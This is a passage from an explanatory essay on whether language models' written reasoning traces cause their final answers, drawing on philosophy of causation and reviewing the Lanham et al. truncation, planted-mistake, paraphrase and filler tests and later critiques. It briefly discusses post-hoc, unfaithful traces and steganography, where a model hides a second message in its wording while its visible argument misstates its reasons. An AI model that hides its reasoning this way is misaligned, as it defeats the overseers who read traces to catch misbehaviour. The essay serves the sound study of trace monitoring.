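# Whether the reasoning traces of language models causally produce their final answers

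## What it would take for written reasoning to produce an answer

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, and then give the answer, 30 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to introduce the subject. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the written steps produced the answer or the model reached 30 some other way, even though the text looks like a record of how the model got there.

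Whether a trace produces the answer matters because engineers read traces to diagnose mistakes, and safety teams read them for signs of misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and used a language model to sort them by what they claim. They estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on treating the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

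### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far, processes it through a fixed number of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One such run is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model produces both the trace and the answer this way, so the network computes the answer from the question and the trace together.

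The fixed number of layers limits how many calculations, each building on the last, the network can do before it must output a token. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit. Once the model has written "13", a later forward pass can start from 13 instead of having to work it out. Later passes can also reuse internal results from earlier ones, but those results only move up the layers, so they do not lengthen the longest possible chain of calculation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought), describes the written tokens as a bottleneck that everything must pass through between one long stage of calculation and the next. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, an example of what researchers call filler tokens, gives the network more room to compute but no way to feed results back into the first layer.

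This is a good reason to expect some traces to be indispensable, but it applies only to problems that need more consecutive steps than one pass allows. A current model can do a lot in one pass. For example, it may well be able to get the perimeter of the 5-12-13 triangle, which is common in textbooks, without writing anything.

An ordinary language model will write a reasoning trace if the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking or contains worked examples, a technique that researchers popularised in 2022. A reasoning model is trained to write a long trace before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that are rewarded. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Such models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI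 solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Some smaller reasoning models are distilled, which means they were trained to imitate the traces of a larger one.

In outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, the common form of this training, a program checks the final answer and nobody scores the trace. This favors useful traces but doesn't directly reward them for describing anything accurately. A correct answer earns the same reward even if the model reached it without using the written steps.

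### Two routes from question to answer

The question is still in the model's input when it writes its answer, so the question can affect the answer by two routes. It can shape the trace, which in turn shapes the answer, or it can act on the answer directly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write these routes as P → C → A and P → A, where P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. A model that uses only the direct route has bypassed its written steps. If the answer was already settled inside the model before the steps appeared, the steps are post-hoc reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found some evidence that this happens. They could sometimes predict a model's choice from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning.

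A model can use both routes at once. *Causal mediation analysis*, a standard statistical method, splits the total effect of one variable on another into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through a third variable. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies it to language models, with the trace as the third variable. In the triangle example, we can change the legs in the question to 9 cm and 12 cm, which makes the right answer 36, but keep the old trace. An answer of 36 would then have come by the direct route, and an answer of 30 would have come through the trace. We can also keep the original question and substitute a trace written for the 9-12-15 triangle, in which case an answer of 36 would have come through the trace.

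In an experiment from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), written reasoning influenced the agents' choice of action more than the prompt did, though the prompt still had some effect. The experimenters paired the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action, then forced the model to act. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. With 90% of the reasoning included, the model's top choice matched the reasoning in 68.9% of these pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, in which the prompt and reasoning pointed to the same action.

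Reading an unaltered trace cannot show whether the model used it to produce the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) illustrates this with small models that simplify an arithmetic expression in two stages, from e₁ to e₂ to e₃. The chain is consistent if the model's e₂ and e₃ are both correct. But a model that computes e₃ from e₂ will produce the same consistent chain as one that computes e₃ directly from e₁. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to replace e₂ with an expression that does not follow from e₁. The output will then depend only on the altered e₂ if the model reasons purely step by step, and only on e₁ if it always skips the middle step.

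### Four things that "the reasoning matters" can mean

An answer depends on the *presence* of a trace if the model would have answered differently without one. It depends on the trace's *correctness* if a wrong step in the trace would have changed the answer. A trace *produced* the answer if, in that particular case, the model reached the answer by using what it had written. A trace is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately describes the process that led to the answer. Researchers also call a trace, or a single step, "load-bearing" if its content affects the final answer.

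How much a model's answers depend on having a trace can differ from how much they depend on the trace being correct, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose experimenters give a model two sets of problems and measure its accuracy on each with its own trace, with no trace, and with a trace into which they have inserted a wrong step.

| Problems | Own trace | No trace | Trace with a wrong step |
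|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| General knowledge | 90% | 88% | 35% |

On multiplication, the model loses 70 points without a trace, but a wrong step in the trace lowers its score by only 10, perhaps because the model keeps writing and recomputes the faulty line. On general knowledge, it hardly needs a trace, but a misleading one lowers its score by 55 points. An experimenter who only removed traces would conclude that the general-knowledge traces did nothing, and one who only planted errors would conclude the same about the multiplication traces. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. Some of the 2023 tests that cut, corrupted and reworded the trace measure the first and others the second, so their results need not agree.

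*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates studies of the trace as a whole from studies of its individual steps, because a trace can produce the answer even when most of its sentences have no effect on it.

Faithfulness comes apart from dependence too. Jia and colleagues break it into three conditions:

- Sufficiency, H(A | C) is low: someone who has only the trace is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
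- Completeness, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0: once the trace is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: altering the trace alters the answer.

None of these conditions implies another. A derivation that ends in "30" is sufficient even if the network didn't use it. A trace can be necessary and still omit something in the prompt that affected the answer, such as a hint that changed it. Only necessity requires an intervention to test.

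Jia and colleagues tried out measures of these conditions on two reasoning models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the experimenters blocked the answer's access to the trace, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than DeepSeek's, the opposite of what one would expect if answers depended more on candid traces. Jia and colleagues treat this as a bias in the measure. They may be right, but the result could also mean that candour and dependence are different properties, and the comparison covers too few models to decide.

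### Causes whose removal changes nothing

The percentages in the table are averages, so they don't show what happened on any one question, especially the many general-knowledge questions that the model gets right with or without a trace. A trace can produce an answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it, for reasons philosophers worked out in a long debate about what it means for one event to cause another.

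The debate starts from an idea David Lewis developed in 1973, that a cause makes a difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), if c and e are distinct events that both occurred, then e *causally depends* on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis took this dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary, because of cases like the following. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and the first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, but he would have shot if she had not. Her shot caused the dictator's death, even though the death does not depend on it, since he would have died either way.

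Philosophers use the term redundant causation when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. It includes preemption, where one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from doing so, and overdetermination, where both causes produce it together, as when two bullets strike at once and each would have been fatal alone. In a model, the written sum may have produced the answer 30 on the original run while a direct route from the question went unused. If an experimenter then deletes the trace, the direct route produces 30 instead, so the experimenter sees no change and learns that there was a backup.

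Lewis handled the assassin case by looking for a chain of events. Once the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the shot. The equivalent for a model would be an event inside the network during the final forward pass on which the answer depends at that moment, such as the transfer of "13" from the trace into a sum. But this approach fails when the backup stays ready until the end. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any stage, because Billy's is right behind it. A model's direct route looks more like Billy's rock than the second assassin, since the question remains in the input up to the last token.

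Two of Lewis's later proposals can be turned into experiments. One was to compare the process with an identical process that has no backup. A researcher could find problems that the model cannot solve without a trace, record what happens inside the network when it answers them, and look for the same pattern on problems it can solve either way. The other, from 2000, was to replace the yes-or-no question with a question of *influence*, by changing each candidate cause a little and seeing which changes show up in the effect. If a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance, varying the two orders separately shows whose order they followed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* did something like this by mismatching prompts and reasoning, and found that the model's output followed the reasoning rather than the prompt.

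Critics replied to Lewis that the sergeant has influence too, if we imagine him shouting something different and earlier. The theory needs a limit on how far an imagined change may stray from what happened, and so do experiments on traces. Experimenters sometimes insert off-policy text, which the model would be unlikely to write itself. The model's response to such text may reveal little about how it responds to text it wrote itself.

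In everyday life, an event rarely has two causes that would each have been sufficient to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this redundancy is common in neural networks, citing components that take over a function when researchers disable the component that normally performs it. The paper concludes that methods based on disabling parts probably miss many real causes. It studies components inside the network, but deleting a reasoning trace is the same type of method.

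The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. For cases involving chance, Lewis said that an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. If a trace raises the chance of a correct product from 20% to 90%, the product depends on the trace, even though the model might have guessed it without the trace.

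### Having a reason and acting on it

Even if a trace caused an answer, it might not have caused it in the way that a reason does. The distinction comes from the philosophy of action, where the classic source is Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson observed that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both from Gus. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. The question is what distinguishes the reason he acted on from the reason he merely had.

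Davidson's answer was that the haircut reason *caused* the trip. He thought that only a causal link could explain the force of "because" in the idea that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason" (quoted in Speaks, 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). The same point applies to traces, even if we don't assume that models have beliefs or desires. A trace can contain an excellent argument for the answer 30, and the model can answer 30, even though the argument played no part in producing that answer.

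Davidson's theory makes causation a necessary condition for acting on a reason, but he saw that it was not sufficient. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The reasons have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way was.

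Similarly, a trace can cause an answer even when the argument in it does not. For example, the triangle trace might mention a 30 cm ruler at the start, and the network might copy the number from there instead of using the Pythagorean argument. Or a trace might help only because it gives the network more tokens to compute over, whatever the words are. In both cases, deleting the trace would change the answer, so a test of presence would count the reasoning as effective.

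One family of proposals for excluding deviant chains requires the action to be *sensitive* to the reasons, which experiments can test. A climber who lets go on purpose would pull harder if the rope turned out to be sticky, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would slip just the same. The corresponding test is to change 13 to 14 in the trace and see whether the answer becomes 31. If the answer changes as the stated reasons imply over many such edits, that is much better evidence that the reasoning produced it than if the answer changes in some other way.

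Philosophers also study the *basing relation*, which holds between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. This may be a closer parallel than the work on action, since a final answer resembles a conclusion more than a bodily movement. Blake-Turner discusses both literatures in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* (2022) and finds that causal theories dominate each. Their defenders hold that basing is only one kind of causing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reproduces Alvin Plantinga's example of a cause that is not a basis. Someone sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops a cup of tea, and forms the belief that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but was not part of his evidence for it.

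Philosophers have disagreed about whether a belief can be based on a redundant reason, one that supports the belief but does not cause it. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who is convinced by tarot cards that his client is innocent of a murder, and who then finds a complicated but valid argument for the same conclusion. Emotion prevents the argument from influencing him, so only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge, which Alvin Goldman found plainly wrong. Marshall Swain proposed that a reason can count as a basis if it would have caused the belief had the actual causes been missing, so the lawyer's argument could qualify. On Swain's view, a derivation that a model writes after its answer is settled might still be a basis for the answer, provided that the derivation would have been enough by itself to produce it. On a stricter causal view,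 the derivation is not a basis because it played no part in producing the answer.

Kevin McCain's theory suggests a test. He holds that a reason is a direct cause of a belief if changing the reason would change the belief once the other causes are out of the way. In a language model, the other cause is the prompt. Jia and colleagues get it out of the way by blocking the answer's access to it, leaving only the trace. This can show that a trace is able to produce the answer on its own. It can't show whether the trace did so on the original run, when the prompt was also available, just as knowing that Suzy's throw could break the bottle doesn't settle whether her throw or Billy's broke it.

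Some philosophers deny that reasons must be causes. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that to give someone's reason for an action is to give its goal, and that explanation by goals does not reduce to explanation by causes. Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional action is distinguished by a special kind of knowledge that agents have of what they are doing. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, concedes that such philosophers have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal theory by arguing that people so often do what they have reason to do that it would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons played no causal part. For beliefs, Bondy (2017) explains in *Epistemic basing relation* that doxastic accounts look at whether the reason seems to the believer to be a good one. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* mentions Adam Leite as holding that a belief about one's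 reasons is sufficient by itself.

These views would change how we interpret the experiments more than whether we need them. A version of the goal-based account that Löhrer and Sehon defend identifies Mary's reason for eating asparagus by asking what she would have done if it had not been healthy, or not delicious, which is again a counterfactual question. The doxastic accounts do not transfer well to language models, because a model will readily endorse almost any sensible derivation it is shown, so its endorsement is weak evidence that its answer was based on that derivation. Capraru's argument from coincidence does not transfer well either. Traces and answers agree far too often for chance, but they could be linked without either one causing the other.

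### Whether an accurate trace has to be a cause

This last possibility is central to nostalgebraist's criticism of research on faithfulness. People want to know whether a trace reflects how the model actually reached its conclusion. Nobody can check that directly, because nobody has a full account of what the network does. So, nostalgebraist argues, researchers test the easier question of whether the model fits the diagram "question → trace → answer" with no other arrow. If the answer is a function of the trace alone, they call the trace faithful.

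According to nostalgebraist, fitting the diagram is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trace to describe the model's reasoning accurately. It is not necessary because hidden reasoning could cause the trace and the answer separately. For an easy question, one forward pass may be enough to determine the answer, and the trace could accurately describe that reasoning without influencing the answer. Fitting the diagram is not sufficient because a model might write that the answer is A because of B, while hiding in its choice of words a second message (a technique called steganography) that the answer is A because of C. If the second message determines the answer, the reasoning affects the answer only through the trace, but the visible argument is still a false account of why the model answered A.

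The claim about sufficiency is hard to dispute, even if the example is exotic. The claim about necessity is more contentious. Barez and colleagues require the conclusion of a faithful trace to depend causally on the reasoning, though the trace need not spell out every internal computation. Jia and colleagues' necessity condition has the same effect. By either definition, faithfulness is a stronger property than being load-bearing, and nostalgebraist's idle transcript is unfaithful. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "faithful", but it is also substantive. A derivation presented as leading to an answer implies that it did lead there. If the answer was fixed in advance, that implication is false even when every line matches some hidden computation. But a reader who only wants to know whether a false premise lay behind the answer could learn that equally well from an accurate transcript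 that played no part in causing it.

nostalgebraist has a second complaint, about experiments that plant errors. Imagine a volunteer whom an experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine then seizes control of the volunteer's voice and makes it declare that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language of Paris is therefore... At that point the machine switches off, and the volunteer has to supply the last word. "French" is true. "Italian" is consistent with the speech. A volunteer who says "French" has, by the experimenter's standard, revealed that stated reasons do not govern the answer.

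The thought experiment weakens the inference that a model which ignores a planted error also ignores its own steps. It does not show that the model's own steps affected the answer, and with a question this easy they probably didn't. The argument is also much weaker when the problem is hard. A model is unlikely to remember the answer to a long multiplication, so if it still gets the right product after a planted error, it has presumably recomputed it. The recomputation may be in the text after the error, where a reader can find it. It may also have happened inside the network, as in an example from Barez and colleagues in which the trace gives a triangle's third side as 16 and a few lines later, without comment, adds 13 instead.

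## The 2023 tests that cut, corrupted and reworded the trace

The practice of planting errors in traces comes largely from a group at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them and replaced them with filler tokens, and checked how each change affected the model's answers. Other researchers adopted these tests and still use them. The original figures are out of date because they describe models that predate reasoning models and wrote about four sentences per question.

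Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out a particular way a trace could be unfaithful, and did not expect any single test to prove a trace faithful. They cut and corrupted traces to look for post-hoc reasoning. They used filler tokens to test whether a trace helps only by allowing the network more computation, and reworded traces to test whether the choice of words carries hidden information.

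### The model and the questions

The main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Anthropic had tuned it with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections on which the researchers expected explicit reasoning to help. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service examination. MMLU covers 57 exam subjects. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

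For each question, the researchers sampled 100 traces by starting the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". They then added a prompt for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave each option. In one AQuA problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, chose D, and gave D again after the final prompt. It usually stated its answer twice like this, once near the end of the trace and once afterwards, which affects how to interpret the tests.

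The researchers used software to split each trace into sentences and treated each sentence as a step. The traces had four sentences on average, and 89% had between three and six.

### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues call their truncation test early answering. They first removed the whole trace, then kept only its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. Each time, they prompted the model to answer immediately from the shortened trace, without writing more reasoning, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the complete trace. If the two already match after one sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to the answer and may be post-hoc.

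The *area over the curve* summarises a whole task in one number. The curve plots the share of traces that already lead to their final answer against the fraction of the trace kept. It ends at 100%, because the complete trace leads to the final answer by definition. The area over the curve is 1 minus the area under it. This number is large if answers keep changing until late in the trace and zero if they never change.

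Take an invented four-sentence trace for the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm:

1. The third side is the square root of 25 + 144.
2. That is 13 cm.
3. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13.
4. The answer is 30 cm.

Suppose a weak model answers 17 without any trace, because it just adds the two legs. It still answers 17 after the first sentence, but 30 after the second and at every later cut. The matches with the final answer at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace are then 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. If we join these points with straight lines, we get four strips, each 0.25 wide:

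Area under the curve = 0.25 × (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.625

Area over the curve = 1 − 0.625 = 0.375

A model that answered 30 from the start would score 0, and one that answered 30 only after the last sentence would score 0.875. Lanham and colleagues do not give a formula for the area, so the straight lines are an assumption. To combine traces of different lengths, they calculated an area for each length and weighted it by how common that length was. If 40% of the traces on a task had four sentences and an area of 0.30, and 60% had three sentences and an area of 0.20, the task would score 0.24.

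Lucky guesses lower the maximum score. AQuA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random until the last sentence would match its final answer 20% of the time, and would score 0.70 on four-sentence traces instead of 0.875. A score of 0.44 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The results varied widely by task. This table gives the area for truncation, the area for planted mistakes, and the model's accuracy without and with a trace.

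| Task | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

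On AQuA, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and the answer rarely settled before the last two sentences of the trace. On the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

How much the traces influenced answers was only weakly related to how much they improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest area, although traces raised accuracy by only about one point. On HellaSwag, traces lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the area was larger than on four tasks where they helped. This can happen if traces turn right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, or more often. So researchers cannot judge how much a model depends on its traces from how much they improve its score.

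### Planting a mistake

For error insertion, Lanham and colleagues picked one sentence in a trace and had a second language model, which had not gone through the assistant training, rewrite it with a mistake. This model's prompt contained the question, the original sentence and a few examples of sentences altered in this way. The researchers kept the trace before the chosen sentence, added the faulty version and discarded the rest. The original model then continued reasoning from the mistake to the end, and the researchers then prompted it for the final answer.

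In the Huhulian problem, the planted sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, though D, the correct 7.2%, was slightly nearer. The altered premise changed the calculation, which changed the answer, as it would if the model were following its stated reasons.

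The tasks ranked in almost the same order as under truncation, except that MMLU and HellaSwag swapped places. All eight areas were larger than under truncation, ranging from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA. Part of the increase may be due to chance, because the model samples new text after the mistake, and a new continuation can end in a different answer even if nothing is wrong with the sentence before it. An error in the other direction is also likely, because the researchers estimated only that at least 80% of the planted sentences contained a plausible mistake. The rest may have been less likely to change an answer.

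Letting the model continue the trace makes this test fairer than the one in nostalgebraist's thought experiment, where the volunteer could supply only the last word. But it also makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret, since a model that corrects the mistake in its text is still using the trace.

How a model lays out its reasoning also affects how often a mistake in the trace changes the answer. A companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), applied the same two tests to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 questions from four collections. A planted mistake changed 9.6% of answers that followed an ordinary trace. When the prompt made the model split each question into subquestions and answer them one after another, a mistake changed 28.7% of answers. The figure rose to 33.6% when the model answered the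 subquestions in separate contexts and then combined the results. Accuracy was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8% respectively. The model and questions were the same throughout, so the difficulty of a question does not alone determine how much the answer depends on the trace.

### Rewording the trace

To test for hidden messages (steganography), Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword parts of each trace without changing the information they conveyed. They did not give this model the question, so it could not steer the text towards the right answer.

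They reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, as in the truncation test. Each time, the original model finished the reasoning from there and then answered. They didn't reword whole traces because the model almost always states its answer in the last few sentences. A paraphrase would have preserved the answer, and the model could have repeated it.

Accuracy with reworded traces closely matched accuracy with the originals on almost all tasks, however much of the trace was reworded. If the benefit came from the exact wording, accuracy should have dropped towards the level without a trace. This result is informative mainly for AQuA, where a trace added 15 points. On ARC Easy the model scored 96% without a trace, so there was no benefit for rewording to remove.

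The researchers also checked how often a reworded trace led to the same answer as the original. For most tasks and trace lengths, agreement rose smoothly as more of the trace was reworded, presumably because a longer reworded part determined more of the argument's content. If the original wording had carried a coded message, a partial paraphrase would have broken it and the model would have had to rebuild it from the question, so rewording more of the trace should not have increased agreement. On six-sentence traces for AQuA and LogiQA, agreement rose more slowly at first. Lanham and colleagues allow that some encoding might be present in those traces, but the accuracy results suggest that it contributed little.

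Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy either. Together, the two null results leave the ordinary content of the sentences as the best explanation for the 15-point gain on AQuA.

### Larger models and easier sums

Lanham and colleagues next compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Running every test on every model would have taken too much computing, so they measured only how often each model gave the same answer with and without its trace. This is the truncation test with the whole trace removed, and it had predicted the results of the full tests well.

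On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer in response to the trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On every task except AQuA and LogiQA, it did so more often than models of any other size. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from their traces, and the researchers suspect that they could not yet use them. Dependence on the trace thus rose with size as models became able to reason in writing, then fell as they became able to answer without it.

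Multiple-choice question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers also created addition problems. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write out the sum instead of choosing an option. In one sample, the largest model added eight numbers in pairs, wrote 181 + 140 + 79 + 92, and got the correct answer, 492. The researchers left out the two smallest models because those models often failed to give an integer.

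Models of a given size gave the same answer with and without a trace more often when the sums were easier. On the same type of sum, larger models did so more often than smaller ones. Both results fit the limit on how many consecutive calculations a network can do in one forward pass. A large model may be able to add two numbers in a single pass, but adding sixteen requires tracking many more intermediate results.

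Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning might have to use a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks. That goes further than their evidence, which concerns how much the answer depends on the trace, not whether the trace is accurate.

### A score that follows accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of openly available models: Llama 2, Pythia DPO, and FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2. They used the same eight collections and the same score, which counts how often the two answers agree across a set of questions D:

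Unfaithfulness = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[answer without trace = answer with trace]

The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they do not.

The trend partly reappeared in the Llama 2 and Pythia models. In Llama 2, agreement rose between 7 and 70 billion parameters on five of the eight tasks, for example from 76% to 92% on ARC Easy. It fell on the other three, including AQuA, where it dropped from 46% to 39% while accuracy with a trace rose from 22% to 35%. In Pythia, agreement first fell with size and then rose, but the turning point was around 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, so there is no single size at which traces matter most.

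The addition results gave less support to the 2023 findings, which suggested that the model size most dependent on its traces should be smaller for easier sums. Among the Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter one depended most on its traces for both two-digit and three-digit sums. Bentham and colleagues tested only three sizes of Llama 2, which may be too few to reveal a shift.

Their main objection is that the score can reflect a preference for one answer letter rather than answers worked out in advance. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, favoured one letter and gave the same answer with and without a trace on 99.6% of AQuA questions. Its accuracy was about 25% either way, so it had not worked out the answers. On TruthfulQA, where the right answer in the dataset is always A, the same model scored 100% without a trace, but only 26% when the experimenters shuffled the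 options.

To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a trace, changing the order of the options the second time, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided the original score by this rate. The small models' unfaithfulness scores, which had seemed high, became low relative to those of capable models. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues found it implausible that a more accurate model should automatically have less faithful reasoning, and warned against using the score to measure faithfulness.

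The correction probably produces some of that correlation. When the options are shuffled, a model that always chooses A repeats its letter every time, so dividing by that rate leaves its score unchanged. A model that always finds the same correct option among four repeats its letter about a quarter of the time, and dividing by 0.25 multiplies its score by four. But Bentham and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving the model a different order of options with and without the trace, and accuracy then accounted for 86% of the variation.

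Accuracy is hard to remove as a factor because it limits how often the answers with and without a trace can differ. On ARC Easy in 2023, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace. Both answers must therefore have been right on at least 92% of questions, so they could differ on at most 8%, and this score could not have shown high dependence on that task. On AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without a trace and 43% with one, the answers could have differed on every question.

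The objection defeats the use of the score as a measure of faithfulness. The score still indicates whether a model needs a trace to reach its answer, and models that don't need one are, unsurprisingly, also accurate. But it can't detect redundant causation, in which the trace produces a correct answer that the model would have reached without it.

Later attempts to check such scores against an independent standard have also gone badly. Lanham and colleagues had acknowledged that, without independently knowing a model's real reasoning, they could not tell how much weight each test deserved. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to supply that knowledge by changing the facts encoded in models. They altered one version of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Both versions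 should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. A good measure should therefore give the first version a higher score for an explanation that mentions Berlin than for one that mentions London.

Zaman and Srivastava evaluated all four 2023 tests and three other measures on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Every measure often did no better than random choice. But their setup put the tests at a disadvantage. In the main experiments, they put the false facts into the prompt and wrote the off-policy explanations themselves. Because both explanations support the same answer, a test based only on whether the answer changes can do little to distinguish them.

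Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, instead used human judgements of faithfulness as the standard. They examined a later version of the truncation test, which removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the original answer changes. On 633 traces from two open models, the test scored a trace that people had labelled faithful above one they had labelled unfaithful only about 35% of the time. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels at least as well as any of the mechanical scores.

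The reversal was sharpest for correct answers, where traces that people considered faithful averaged 0.23 and those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so removing the step changes little. If so, the test gives lower scores to traces from models that can solve the problem. However, the labels are human judgements, not records of what the network computed, so the disagreement does not by itself prove the test wrong.

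Researchers still use the area over the curve despite these problems. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models to write traces that other models could continue to the same answer. They report improvements of up to 4.6 points in the truncation area as evidence of greater faithfulness. They measured accuracy at each cut instead of agreement with the model's own final answer, which ties the score even more directly to accuracy. Unless the calculation corrects for it, a question that the model gets wrong at every cut will increase the area even though the trace had no effect on the answer.

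### Where the trace states the answer

Traces often end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". If corrupting the end of a trace changes the model's final answer, the model may have been using the reasoning there or copying the number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) separated these possibilities with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems whose worked solutions end with such a sentence.

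Garcia divided each worked solution into a beginning, a middle and an end, and corrupted one part at a time with changes such as swapping plus and minus signs or raising numbers by one. The model then had to answer from the altered solution. Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, got 97% right with the intact solution and 6% with no solution. Corrupting the beginning or the middle made no difference, but corrupting the end reduced accuracy to 21%. Taken alone, these results suggest that the crucial reasoning happens in the final steps.

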